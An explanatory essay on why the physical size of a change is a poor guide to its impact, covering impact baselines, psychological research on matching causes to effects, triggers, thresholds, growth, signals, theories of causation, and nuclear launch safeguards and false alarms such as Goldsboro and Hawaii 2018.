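# Why the physical size of a change is a poor guide to its impact

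## What do "size" and "impact" mean, and why would anyone expect them to match?

People use the word "big" to describe both how much of the world a change alters and how much the change matters. A change can be big in one sense and small in the other. An officer who turns a launch key in a missile control centre moves only a few grams of metal, and a nuclear war may follow. If some process rearranged the stars of a galaxy too remote for anyone ever to reach or be affected by, it would move more mass than humans ever have, but no one would be better or worse off.

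People who compare projects, accidents or policies usually have figures for size, such as tonnes, megawatt-hours or hectares, but seldom have a figure for impact, so they are tempted to use size as a proxy. Whether this is safe depends partly on physics, since some mechanisms turn small causes into large effects, and partly on what it means for a change to matter, which is much less settled.

### Physical size

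The physical size of a change is the amount of matter or energy, or the number of physical variables, that an event alters, regardless of what anyone cares about. The three measures in this definition (energy released, mass moved and number of variables altered) do not agree with one another.

On a building site, a digger lifts ten tonnes of gravel by one metre, which takes about 98 kilojoules of useful work. A generator burns a litre of petrol, which weighs about three quarters of a kilogram and releases roughly 32 megajoules, over three hundred times the energy needed for the lift. Someone in the office overwrites a one-terabyte hard disk, which uses a few tens of kilojoules and moves almost no matter, but resets eight trillion bits, perhaps half of which change value. The petrol is the largest of these changes by energy, the gravel by mass, and the disk by number of variables.

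The disk ranks first only if the gravel counts as one object with one new height. In a description that lists the position of every atom, lifting the gravel changes something like 10²⁹ variables, and the disk ranks far below it. Counting altered variables therefore requires first deciding which variables there are. A *state* is a full description of a situation at one moment, in some chosen vocabulary, and the choice of vocabulary can reverse a ranking by size even before anyone asks which changes matter.

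### Impact, and what to compare it with

Impact is how much a change matters. This definition is provisional because it leaves open to whom the change matters and by what standard, and those questions are most of the difficulty. *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019), an illustrated essay on why people regard some events as a big deal, uses the example of a traffic jam, which is a serious matter for a commuter who is late and of no interest to anyone else. In another example, the Sun explodes, which kills everyone on Earth but looks like a bright star to a creature on a distant planet. The explosion releases the same energy in both cases, so its physical size can't explain the difference in impact.

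Turner also uses the Sun to argue that impact is comparative. People who had grown up expecting it to explode would find it momentous to learn that it won't. The Sun's survival has no impact on anyone else, because they already expect it. Comparing events with what people expected is useful for explaining why news feels important, but judging an action requires comparing its results with what would have happened otherwise.

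Research on limiting artificial agents' side effects (changes that an action causes but its purpose does not require) made the question precise, because a designer who wants an agent to avoid needless impact has to write a formula for impact. The formula must specify exactly what the action's results are compared with.

The *baseline* is the situation with which one compares the result of an action. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews three possible baselines. Each has problems, which can be illustrated with the example of a landowner who drains a marsh.

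One way to measure impact is to compare the world now with the world before the action. This counts everything that has happened since as the landowner's impact, including the neighbours' new barns. Anyone trying to keep this measure low would have a reason to stop the neighbours building, which Naiff and Goel call the interference problem.

Another possible baseline is the world as it would have been if the landowner had never acted. The barns no longer count towards the impact, since the neighbours would have built them anyway. But if there are houses on the drained land forty years later, flooding it again would count as reducing the impact, because it would bring the world closer to this baseline. Naiff and Goel call this the offsetting problem, and they observe that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because other people have made decisions that rely on it. They accept that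 some changes should be undone. For example, someone who opens a door to fetch the groceries should close it again.

The remaining candidate for a baseline is the world as it would be if the actor did nothing from now on. This baseline gives no reason to undo the past, but doing nothing can be harmful, as when a car enters a bend with nobody steering and leaves the road. Using it also means deciding how far ahead to look, since a short view misses delayed effects.

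To judge the impact of a single past event, we naturally compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which is roughly what historians and courts do. Physical size needs a baseline too. Without one, the Earth's motion along its orbit, about 2.6 million kilometres every day, would dwarf almost every other change we measured.

### Three standards for impact

The word "matters" is vague, and there are three rival standards that could replace it. Under the first, an event's impact is the amount of physical change it causes. Under the value standard, impact is the amount of good or bad the event adds or removes. Under the options standard, it is the event's effect on what people (or other agents) can still do afterwards.

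A table with one case in each cell shows where the physical standard has a problem.

| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Small physical change** | A pebble shifts by a metre on an empty beach | A launch key turns and missiles follow |
| **Large physical change** | Stars that nobody can reach change places | A large asteroid strikes the Earth |

The physical standard gives the right answer for the pebble and the asteroid but the wrong one for the key and the stars. The key's high impact depends on the baseline, since the missiles must otherwise have stayed in their silos. Its row in the table depends on where one draws the boundary of the event, because the turn of the key is tiny but the war that follows is physically enormous. A defender of the physical standard can therefore count the war as part of the change and call the change large, though the standard would still be wrong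 about the stars.

It is reasonable to expect size and impact to match, because they go together in much of everyday experience. A heavier hammer drives a nail further, and a bigger fire burns down more of the street, just as an asteroid does more damage than a pebble.

### The habit of matching causes to effects

Psychologists have long suspected that people expect causes to resemble their effects. Nisbett and Ross (1980) called this assumption the resemblance criterion, and Einhorn and Hogarth (1986) also proposed that people use similarity as a cue when judging what caused what. According to *Consequence-Cause Matching* (LeBoeuf and Norton, 2010), the early tests mostly involved children and simple physical causes, such as whether a loud sound came from a heavy lever or a light one.

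People suspect a conspiracy more often when an assassin kills the target than when the attempt fails. LeBoeuf and Norton, citing McCauley and Jacques (1979) among others, mention a possible reason, which is that conspiracies seem more effective than lone gunmen. If so, the inference may be sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone believes plots and lone gunmen are equally common, but that plots succeed 60% of the time and lone gunmen 30%. A death should then raise that person's estimate of a plot from 50% to 67% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3)), and a failed attempt should lower it to 36% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.7)). The size of the outcome is evidence about the cause here, so it would be a mistake to ignore it.

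To show that people are making an error, then, an experimenter has to make the severity of the outcome independent of its cause. LeBoeuf and Norton did this by having a third party determine how bad the outcome was. In their first experiment, participants read about a student whose computer crashed the day before a major paper was due, destroying the work. In one version, the professor refused an extension, and the student failed the class and lost a job offer. In the other, the professor granted the extension and all went well. Participants then chose between two causes for the crash, a malicious virus affecting users worldwide or a badly installed cooling fan. The professor's decision had no bearing on why the computer crashed, so the two groups should have answered alike.

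Three further experiments had the same structure. In one, an assassin kills the president of a small country, and the British prime minister's later actions either start a world war or calm things down. In another, participants were told either that John F. Kennedy's assassination had prolonged the Vietnam War, leading to 40,000 American deaths, or that it had not prolonged the war. In the last, every animal in a zoo catches a disease, which the keepers bring under control either late or in time. Participants say whether a new bear or a new rabbit brought it in.

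| Event | Participants | "Large" cause on offer | Chose it after a large consequence | Chose it after a small consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crash | 129 | Worldwide virus | 73% | 56% |
| Invented assassination | 74 | Conspiracy | 76% | 54% |
| Kennedy assassination | 224 | Conspiracy | 75% | 64% |
| Zoo disease | 130 | Bear | 36% | 20% |

All four differences are in the same direction, but their statistical significance is borderline. The p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the consequence had no influence) range from .04 to .055, and the customary cutoff is .05. The percentages come from a March 2010 draft. LeBoeuf and Norton (2012) report the same effect for the crash in the finished article.

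A "large" cause in that table can be a serious one rather than a physically big one. A computer virus weighs nothing and a cooling fan is a solid object, but when LeBoeuf and Norton asked 199 other students which was the more severe problem, 72% picked the virus. Participants in the main experiment were therefore matching one kind of seriousness to another. Only the zoo experiment offered causes that differed in bodily size, so it is the most direct evidence that people connect physical size with impact. A larger outcome did make people more likely to choose the larger animal, but 64% of those who read that most of the animals had died still chose the rabbit.

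It is less certain why people tend to match the size of a cause to the size of its consequence. LeBoeuf and Norton suspect a wish to see the world as orderly. They asked 139 students to write about a time when life had seemed either predictable or unpredictable, and then gave them the computer crash story. Among those who had written about unpredictability, 44% blamed the virus after the large consequence and 20% after the small one. Among those who had written about predictability, the figures were 43% and 41%, almost no difference. The result fits their explanation, but the same story had led 73% to blame the virus in the first experiment, and a shift that large between samples is a reason to be careful about the exact numbers. In *Trying to make sense of the world* (2011), a press summary of their article, they describe matching as one small way people manage uncertainty.

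The habit can also be weakened by reminding people that small causes sometimes have large effects. In another experiment, some students watched a clip from *The Simpsons* in which a time traveller's trivial acts in the past have enormous consequences, while others watched a clip about advertising. They all then read the version of the crash in which the student loses the job. Among the 148 students whose answers counted, 44% of those who saw the time-travel clip blamed the virus, compared with 59% of those who saw the advertising clip. That difference is too small to be secure (p = .07). The difference was clearer on a follow-up question, where 22% of the time-travel group and 40% of the advertising group wanted the university to spend a million-dollar grant on virus protection rather than on scholarships.

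### Later and parallel tests

Other researchers have found the same tendency with different stories, which is some reassurance because the individual results are thin. *Balancing Causes and Consequences* (2010) reports two experiments. The first varied the seriousness of an airline accident or an outbreak of illness and offered participants two grand causes and two modest ones. For the accident, the grand causes included a terrorist bomb and the modest ones included an electrical malfunction. Participants favoured grand causes more when the event was more serious. The second experiment used the assassination of President Garfield, whom the Canadian student participants had apparently never heard of. The preference reversed when the experimenters first undermined participants' belief that large events have large causes. That reversal is hard to explain if participants were only responding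 to some other clue in the stories.

In an earlier paper, *A major event has a major cause*, Leman and Cinnirella returned to the comparison between killings and failed attempts. Their 64 participants each read one of four versions of a story about an attack on a fictional president and rated the likelihood of eight statements. Whether the president died may itself be evidence about the attacker, so this design separates bias from sensible inference less cleanly than the one using the professor's decision about the extension.

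The tendency also has limits. Van Prooijen and Van Dijk (2014), in *When consequence size predicts belief in conspiracy theories*, told participants that an opposition leader in an African country had either died in a car crash or survived it. Those told of the death believed more strongly in a conspiracy, but only if they took the perspective of that country's citizens. The size of the consequence was relative to the people it affected, much as it is with Turner's traffic jam.

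More recently, *The Psychological Origins of Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* (Vonasch, Dore and Felicite, 2022) reported two online experiments that tested a total of 577 participants on invented conspiracy theories. People believed the theories most readily when the event was big and socially important and the official explanation was small. This supports the general idea with a larger sample, but it does not repeat the crash or the zoo experiment.

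All of these experiments ask people to infer an unknown cause from a known consequence. A planner who assumes that a small physical change will have little impact is reasoning the other way, from cause to consequence. It would be surprising if people expected size and impact to match in only one direction, but applying these results to the planner is still an extrapolation.

The experiments also don't show that the habit usually misleads. Their design guarantees an error, because the consequence has no bearing on the cause. Outside the laboratory the two are often connected, and LeBoeuf and Norton allow that matching may overextend the correct observation that large actions often produce large results. Gagliardi's (2023) review, *The role of cognitive biases in conspiracy beliefs*, classes the habit under the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how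 well it resembles the typical case. Gagliardi describes heuristics of this sort as accurate on average but wrong in systematic ways. For example, a person who expects the heavier lorry to do more damage in a collision will usually be right, but may well misjudge the impact of a small object such as a key.

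## How can a small physical change have a large effect?

A small physical change can have a large effect through four mechanisms. It can trigger a process that gets its energy from another source, as turning a key can. It can cross a threshold below which nothing happens, start a quantity multiplying, or convey a message that somebody acts on. Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same event, such as a forest fire, but the size of the effect is calculated differently for each.

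### Triggers

A *trigger* is a small event that releases energy or activity already stored in a system. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell discussed such events in an 1873 talk to a Cambridge club, *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*. One of his examples is a rock that frost has loosened and left balanced on a mountainside.

Suppose the rock weighs one tonne and sits behind a lip of stone one centimetre high, 300 metres above the valley floor. Lifting a mass *m* through a height *h* takes energy *mgh*, where *g* is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 newtons per kilogram. Lifting the rock over the lip therefore takes 98 joules, which one person with a crowbar can supply. The fall to the valley releases 2.9 million joules, about 30,000 times as much.

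The mass cancels out of that ratio, which is the depth of the drop divided by the height of the lip. If the lip were a millimetre high, the ratio would be 300,000, though the rock would do the same damage at the bottom. The ratio has no upper limit, because the lip can be as low as we like. Maxwell wrote that the work needed to start such a process "bears no definite proportion to the energy developed".

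None of this violates the conservation of energy, a principle that the German physician Robert Mayer helped establish. In 1842 he argued that a cause is equal to its effect, meaning that a given amount of motion always turns into the same amount of heat. Firing a gun with a light pull of the trigger seems to be a counterexample. Mayer addressed this in an 1876 essay, *Über Auslösung* ("On Release"), which Lucas Pires Ramos translated into Portuguese in 2023 as *Sobre a Deflagração*. He distinguished two senses of "cause". In the first, the cause turns into the effect, so their quantities must match. In the second, the cause only sets a process going, and the quantities have no fixed relation. The rock's height is the cause of the crash in the first sense, and the crowbar is the cause in the second.

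Triggers can also set off other triggers. In Mayer's example, a little heat from friction lights a match, which then starts a much larger fire. Striking the match takes roughly a joule or less, the burning match gives off about a thousand joules, and a bonfire of 100 kilograms of dry wood gives off about 1.6 billion.

With school mechanics, we can calculate both the work needed to move the rock and the energy of its fall. Mayer's conclusion that release lies outside mathematics, because nobody can count it in units, therefore seems too strong. But we can't calculate the energy of the fall from the work alone, without knowing about the mountain.

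Mayer also thought triggers appeal to people because they like to get the largest results from the smallest means. He remembered spending free afternoons in his youth at a sawmill, pressing a lever that opened the sluice and set the machinery moving. He saw the same taste in arsonists and in people who wreck trains by rolling stones onto the track. Maxwell took a more cheerful view and thought that all great human achievements depend on exploiting situations of this kind. Some triggers occur naturally, like the balanced rock, but engineers also build them into guns, switches and sluices so that a person can control a great deal of energy with very little effort.

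### Thresholds

Sometimes a change has no lasting effect until it passes a limit. Consider a wardrobe two metres tall and 60 centimetres deep, with its weight spread evenly. If someone tilts it forward slightly and lets go, it drops back onto its base. It falls over only if its centre of gravity has passed beyond its front edge, which happens at the angle whose tangent is the depth divided by the height (0.6 / 2 = 0.3), or about 16.7 degrees. Writing θ for the tilt at which the person lets go, the response is:

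- final tilt = 0° if θ is less than 16.7°
- final tilt = 90° if θ is more than 16.7°

The same extra degree of tilt has quite different results depending on where it comes.

| Tilt before | Tilt after one more degree | Difference the extra degree makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1° | None: the wardrobe drops back either way |
| 8° | 9° | None: the wardrobe drops back either way |
| 16° | 17° | The wardrobe falls over instead of dropping back |
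| 24° | 25° | None: the wardrobe falls over either way |

The degree of tilt that topples the wardrobe takes less work than the others. If the wardrobe weighs 60 kilograms, the first degree requires about 3 joules, because it raises the centre of gravity by about five millimetres. Near the balance point the centre of gravity hardly rises, and the push from 16 degrees to the point of toppling takes less than 0.05 joules. This small push has such a large effect only because somebody has already tilted the wardrobe through the previous sixteen degrees.

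Size is a better guide to impact when nobody knows how close an object is to its threshold. If the wardrobe could already be leaning at any angle between 0 and 16.7 degrees, all equally likely, tilting it one more degree has about a 6% chance of toppling it (1 / 16.7), and tilting it two more degrees has about a 12% chance. The expected damage is proportional to the extra tilt, even though the wardrobe will either break or be undamaged.

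The falling wardrobe also releases stored energy, so the last degree is a trigger as well. But the two mechanisms don't always occur together. Maxwell describes a type of crystal in which a ray of light travelling almost exactly along a special axis emerges in a very different direction if its angle changes slightly. The energy comes from the light, not the crystal. Maxwell then says that stored energy is common to "all such cases", which is true of his rock and explosives but doesn't seem to be true of the crystal.

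### Growth

Some small changes become large by making copies of themselves. If a quantity starts at *N*₀ and doubles *n* times, it reaches *N*₀ × 2ⁿ. If the number of cases of an infection doubles every three days, one case becomes 1,024 after 30 days (ten doublings) and 1,048,576 after 60 days (twenty doublings). Someone who judged the outbreak by its size at 30 days would underestimate its size at 60 days by a factor of about a thousand.

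Doubling can't continue indefinitely. Thirteen doublings would take 1.05 million cases to 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. Growth slows as it uses up what it depends on, such as people without immunity in an epidemic or dry wood in a fire.

A small change may also never start to grow. Suppose one infected person enters a population where each case infects two others on average. The number of new cases then tends to double with each round of infection, although the outbreak may still die out by chance. If the same person, carrying the same amount of virus, instead enters a population where enough people are immune that each case infects only 0.9 others on average, the expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 cases, including the first.

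That patient's effect also depends on what would have happened without them. If a second infected traveller was going to arrive three days later anyway, and cases double every three days, the first traveller only brings the epidemic forward by a little under five days. This is still bad, but much less bad than causing an epidemic that would not otherwise have happened.

Nineteenth-century writers tended to group growth with triggers. Maxwell lists the spore that blights all the potatoes next to the spark that kindles a forest. Mayer compares yeast in a sugar solution to glowing tinder in a heap of dry sawdust, and he describes contagion as a kind of ferment. The comparison is reasonable, because yeast and fire both use energy that was already there. But a trigger such as the sluice lever acts only once, while a spore produces more spores that can each do the same, so it matters a great deal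 when someone intervenes.

### Signals

A traffic light turns red, and a driver fifty metres away stops a 1.5-tonne car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. The brakes turn about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy into heat. As a rough estimate, the red light entering the driver's eyes in one second carries ten billionths of a joule, so stopping the car involves over ten trillion times as much energy as the signal. A brighter lamp would not make the car brake proportionally harder.

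A signal affects the world through what its reader does. We can write its effect as a difference:

effect of a message = what the reader does after receiving it − what the reader would have done without it

The light makes no difference if the driver is looking at a phone or has already stopped for a pedestrian. It also makes no difference to a passenger, who can see it but can't brake.

The amount of information in a change, like its energy, is a poor guide to its impact. Engineers measure information in bits, and a message that selects one of *N* equally likely possibilities carries log₂ *N* bits. A "yes" or "no" answer therefore carries one bit if both answers were equally likely, whether the question was about marriage or about sugar in tea. Adding a zero to the sum on a payment order changes one character and may ruin somebody, while printing the whole order in a different typeface changes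 the shape of every character but not the amount the bank pays.

A signal may need no energy. Suppose an owner tells an agent, "If you haven't heard from me by noon, sell the house." At noon the agent has heard nothing, and sells. The silence leads to the sale because the owner gave that instruction earlier and the agent follows it.

Maxwell included "the little word which sets the world a fighting" in his list, and he understood that a word's effect depends on the listener. He remarked that a tactful person says the right word at the right time, while an ill-timed admonition only hardens the listener's heart. He also applied the idea of control without power to the mind. He thought the conservation of energy meant that the soul could not drive an animal's body the way a mainspring drives a watch. It must act more like a steersman, who directs a vessel but does not propel it.

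Signals and triggers often work in sequence. In a nuclear launch system, for example, people act on an order by releasing energy that others stored years before. In his essay, Mayer compares human nerves to telegraph wires. The nerves carry a message at about 30 metres per second to muscles, which then do the work.

### Must a cause pass something on to its effect?

A hammer drives a nail by transferring some of its energy to it, but a red light does not stop a car this way. Philosophers disagree about whether both are causes in the same sense. *Energetic, informational, and triggering causes* (1997), a short philosophical article, lists the transfer of energy, the transfer of information and the triggering of either as the three main kinds of causal connection, though not the only ones.

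Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe defended a stricter view, that a cause must be physically linked to its effect. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe explains this link by appealing to conserved quantities, such as energy and momentum, whose total stays the same when objects interact. A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity. A causal interaction is a point where two such paths meet and the objects exchange some of that quantity. If Dowe throws a rock through a window, he causes the window to break, because the rock carries momentum from his hand to the glass.

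This theory allows a small cause to have a large effect. The exchange can be of any size, so the match that lights a bonfire counts as a cause because it passes some heat to the wood. Triggers that remove an obstacle are harder for the theory to explain. When the young Mayer pressed his lever at the sawmill, he opened a gate. The water that then drove the machinery got its energy from its height above the wheel and, apart from friction at the gate, none from him. Similarly, pulling the trigger of a cocked gun moves a catch out of the way of a compressed spring, which already holds the energy it then releases.

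In *Causation by Disconnection*, Schaffer (2000) argues that a cause can have no physical connection to its effect and instead break a connection that was holding the effect back. Salmon and Dowe, who explain causation by physical connection, can't treat these cases as rare exceptions, because they are very common. Muscles work this way, for example. In a resting muscle, a protein covers the places where one kind of filament could grip another and pull. A nerve signal releases calcium inside the muscle cell, which shifts the protein aside, and the muscle contracts using its own supply of energy. Dowe's example of throwing a rock was supposed to be a model case of physical connection, but his decision to throw it moves his arm partly by removing a barrier. Schaffer concludes that a theory of causation has to take account of absences, through some condition about what is necessary or sufficient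 for the effect.

Dowe accepts that these cases lack a physical connection but denies that they are, strictly speaking, causation. He calls them *quasi-causation*. The simplest kind is prevention. Suppose a cat knocks a vase off a shelf and someone catches it. The catch interacts with the fall, and without the catch, the fall would have caused the vase to break. According to Dowe, these two facts are enough for the catch to have prevented the breakage. Genuine causation between the fall and the breakage would have occurred only without the catch. Opening a sluice is more complicated because it stops the gate from preventing something, but Dowe also counts such chains of prevention as quasi-causation.

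Dowe accepts that this view has surprising consequences. For example, holding someone's head under water for five minutes doesn't strictly cause her death, because it prevents her from getting oxygen. He gives two reasons why people think otherwise. First, it is often hard to know whether a process involves a prevention, as may be true of smoking and heart disease. Second, the distinction makes little practical difference, because quasi-causes can also serve as means to an end, raise the chance of an outcome and help to explain it. Arguably they track moral responsibility too.

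Dowe also argues that his opponents must count far too many things as causes. If absences can be causes, then he caused the death of some penguins by failing to hire a plane and fly to the Antarctic to interrupt a shark attack. The usual defence is that his failure was a cause, but one that nobody has any reason to mention. Dowe replies that he can appeal to the same considerations of knowledge, negligence and remoteness. He adds that these don't explain why it sounds wrong to say that he caused a window to stay intact by not throwing a rock at it. He says his own theory explains this easily, because nothing happened and no process connected him to the window. In a companion chapter to Dowe's, Schaffer answers that causation involving absences gives us everything we could want from causation, so there is no good reason to exclude it as Dowe does.

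Dowe's objection about the penguins has some force. But his view implies that drowning someone doesn't really cause her death, which is hard to accept, and the muscle example suggests that he would have to say something similar about almost every human action.

We can judge impact without settling this, because both sides can agree that the saw would have stayed still if the boy had left the lever alone. Dowe's account of prevention already supplies a baseline, since it includes a clause about what would have happened otherwise. An investigator who instead traced the energy that the boy put into the lever could follow it only as far as the gate.

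### Why the change alone is not enough

In all four mechanisms, the effect depends on both the change, *c*, and the state of everything around it, *s*, so we can write it as *f*(*c*, *s*). The physical size of the change depends only on *c*. In the examples above, *s* included the height of a stone lip, the angle a wardrobe had already reached, the number of people without immunity and the driver's understanding of a red light. Even a perfectly accurate measurement of the push, the virus or the light would not include any of these.

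Comparing the sizes of changes can still help predict their relative impact when the surroundings are similar and the response is gradual. Maxwell calls a system stable when an infinitely small variation in its present state makes only an infinitely small difference later, as in the larger motions of the solar system. He calls it unstable when such a variation can make a finite difference in a finite time. He thought the points where this happens, which he called singular points, were isolated, so prediction would succeed most of the time, but that more complex things had more of them. Prediction is harder in chaotic systems because small differences keep growing.

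Because the effect of a small change depends on its surroundings, people can also prevent large effects by changing the system instead of guarding against every small cause. Maxwell mentions gun-cotton, an explosive that sometimes went off by itself in storage. Chemists did not understand exactly when it would explode, but he says they were mainly trying to make a kind that had never exploded under specified conditions, even in long trials that allowed for slight irregularities in how it was made and stored.

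## What do nuclear launch controls show?

Designers of nuclear launch systems face a harder version of the gun-cotton problem. Their weapons must never go off by mistake, but must go off within minutes if the president orders it. The designers therefore let a few small actions release enormous energy, and try to make sure that no other small event can. Declassified documents describe several occasions when something small went wrong, and people still disagree about how dangerous some of these were.

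### From an order to a launch

The United States keeps its land-based nuclear missiles, the Minutemen, in underground silos. Two-person crews control them from separate launch centres. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch procedure at Delta One, a Cold War launch centre in South Dakota that controlled ten missiles.

Only the president could authorise a launch. The order would have reached the two officers as a coded message over a loudspeaker. After checking that it was genuine, they would have unlocked a small red safe and each put a key from it into their console. They would have read codes aloud to each other and turned both keys at the same moment. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. A second "vote" had to come from another launch centre or an airborne command post before gas generators would push open the 80-ton doors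 over the silos. According to *Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, the whole sequence would have taken under five minutes and the missiles' flight 30 minutes.

The later Minuteman III works in much the same way. The crew must first enable the missile with a code, which an officer quoted in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* compares to cocking a pistol. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the crew must then turn a key and three other switches together to send its launch vote.

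### A joule and a warhead

Turning a fairly stiff key takes a torque of about 0.6 newton-metres, so a quarter turn (1.57 radians) takes about one joule of work (0.6 × 1.57 ≈ 0.94). A kiloton is 4.18 trillion joules, so a 300-kiloton warhead releases about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ joules, over a million billion times as much. A launch from Delta One would have needed at least two keys and a second vote, but the few extra joules hardly change the comparison.

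This ratio doesn't measure impact either. The ratio for a red light that stops a car was over ten trillion, only about ninety times smaller, yet drivers stop at red lights every day and nobody considers it a major event.

Training provides a better comparison, because crews regularly turn keys that can't launch anything. They practise in a Missile Procedures Trainer, which simulates a launch centre. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, a history of the programme, describes training and evaluation once or twice a month at Ellsworth Air Force Base. A photograph in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Missileers conduct MPT training* (2023) shows two officers carrying out a simulated key turn. If the trainer's key is as stiff as the real one, turning it takes the same joule of work, but it can at most improve the crew's score.

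A practice launch can even take place in the same room as a real one. Another photograph, from 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* (2016), shows two officers simulating key turns inside a launch centre in the missile complex. Their hand movements alone would not reveal whether the launch was simulated or real. In the notation used earlier, *c* is the same in both cases, and the whole difference in effect comes from *s*, which here includes whether the console has a working connection to a missile and whether anyone has sent a valid order.

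### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in flight over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. An explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Although a large aircraft had come apart, the physical difference between what happened and a nuclear explosion was small.

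Engineers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, examined the bombs and reported that February on what they found, which the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises. As the bomber broke up, it pulled out safety pins and started the sequence that normally follows a deliberate release. The first bomb's parachute opened and the bomb landed intact. It didn't explode because its Arm/Safe switch was still set to "safe". The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery that the bomb needed to explode. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts.

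Judgments of how close the first bomb came to exploding depend on how much one trusts the switch. The evidence in the 1961 report indicates that it worked exactly as intended. Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's weapons safety department, was much more alarmed. In a 1969 memo quoted by KVPR (2013), a Californian public radio station, he wrote that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, reports his finding that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense at the time of the crash, later said that an explosion was averted only because two wires did not cross.

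Jones seems to have the better argument. A switch holding once shows only that it can hold, and the National Security Archive adds that the same type of switch had failed in other incidents. The crash turned the second bomb's switch to "armed", although the same blow left the switch unable to work. These details are easy to misread. The Archive's editor at first thought the second bomb had come closer to detonating, and corrected this after hearing from Eric Schlosser, the journalist who had publicised Jones's memo.

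### Two false attacks, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live warning displays at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles. People who had to be ready for a real attack were looking at a simulated one. In physical terms, some computers had sent the wrong data to some screens.

NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers called off the alert because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles. Newspapers blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software testing the computers had somehow transferred its simulated attack to the regular display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

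The next serious false alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. Displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then 200. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, gave President Carter the timings in the memo *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980). Within two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 more that had supposedly landed. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

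GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, traces the alarm to a faulty component in the communications system. NORAD tested its lines by continually sending attack warnings with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The component, a 46-cent chip, replaced some of the zeros with twos. In the usual computer codes for digits, a 0 and a 2 differ by one bit. Depending on the digit's position, changing that bit can turn a warning of zero missiles into a warning of 2 or 200.

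The officers on duty soon worked out that the data were wrong. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) lists three clues: the sensors showed nothing, the command posts' displays disagreed with one another, and the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. Three days later, NORAD found the fault by running the same equipment again, but the test also led bomber crews to start their engines a second time.

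Accounts differ about how close these alarms came to causing disaster. Hart and Goldwater say the United States was not close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people checked the data at every step and an attack would have required many more decisions. GAO says that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", which is a weaker claim than nearly causing a war, so both could be right. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials were too confident in human checks. He argues that if the false data had arrived during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

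The date of the best-known story from these alarms is uncertain. Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke to a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when a third call told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing about the fortieth anniversary of that alarm, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the alarm that day began in the middle of the night, and a chip writing twos over zeros could produce 2,200, though not 250.

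### Hawaii, 2018

On 13 January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a statewide alert during a drill. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to take shelter and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The physical change at the agency was a computer instruction to send a short text. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) official's testimony to the Senate, says the alert caused widespread panic.

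None of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's safeguards stopped the message. The agency had not required a second officer to confirm such an alert, according to the FCC's final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. It took another message to end the confusion, and the agency was slow to send one. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the first official denial on social media came after 13 minutes, and a correction through the emergency alert system came after 38.

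This alert went to the public and could not launch anything, but accounts of its cause differ. Next TV's *FCC: Human Error, Lack of Safeguards Led to Hawaii's False Alarm* reports that the FCC's preliminary investigators could not tell whether the officer had mistaken the drill for a real attack or had sent the alert by accident. The final report concludes that he believed the threat was real because he had missed or misunderstood the words that identified the exercise. Hawaii's own investigators also blamed poor software design, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. The cause matters for prevention because a clearer screen might stop an officer from selecting the wrong option but would do little to stop one who means to send the alert.

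### How designers respond

To prevent accidents like these, designers mostly require more agreement, or more information, before a dangerous action takes effect. They rarely make the action itself physically larger. A key that took a hundred joules to turn would tire the officer, but it wouldn't make a mistaken order any less convincing.

The two-person rule requires two officers to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer would wrongly turn the key on one occasion in a thousand. If the two officers' errors were unrelated, both would wrongly turn their keys on one occasion in a million. But a false order that convinces one officer will probably convince the other, and then the second officer adds much less protection. For this reason, the crew has to authenticate the order before touching the keys, and the second vote comes from people in another place.

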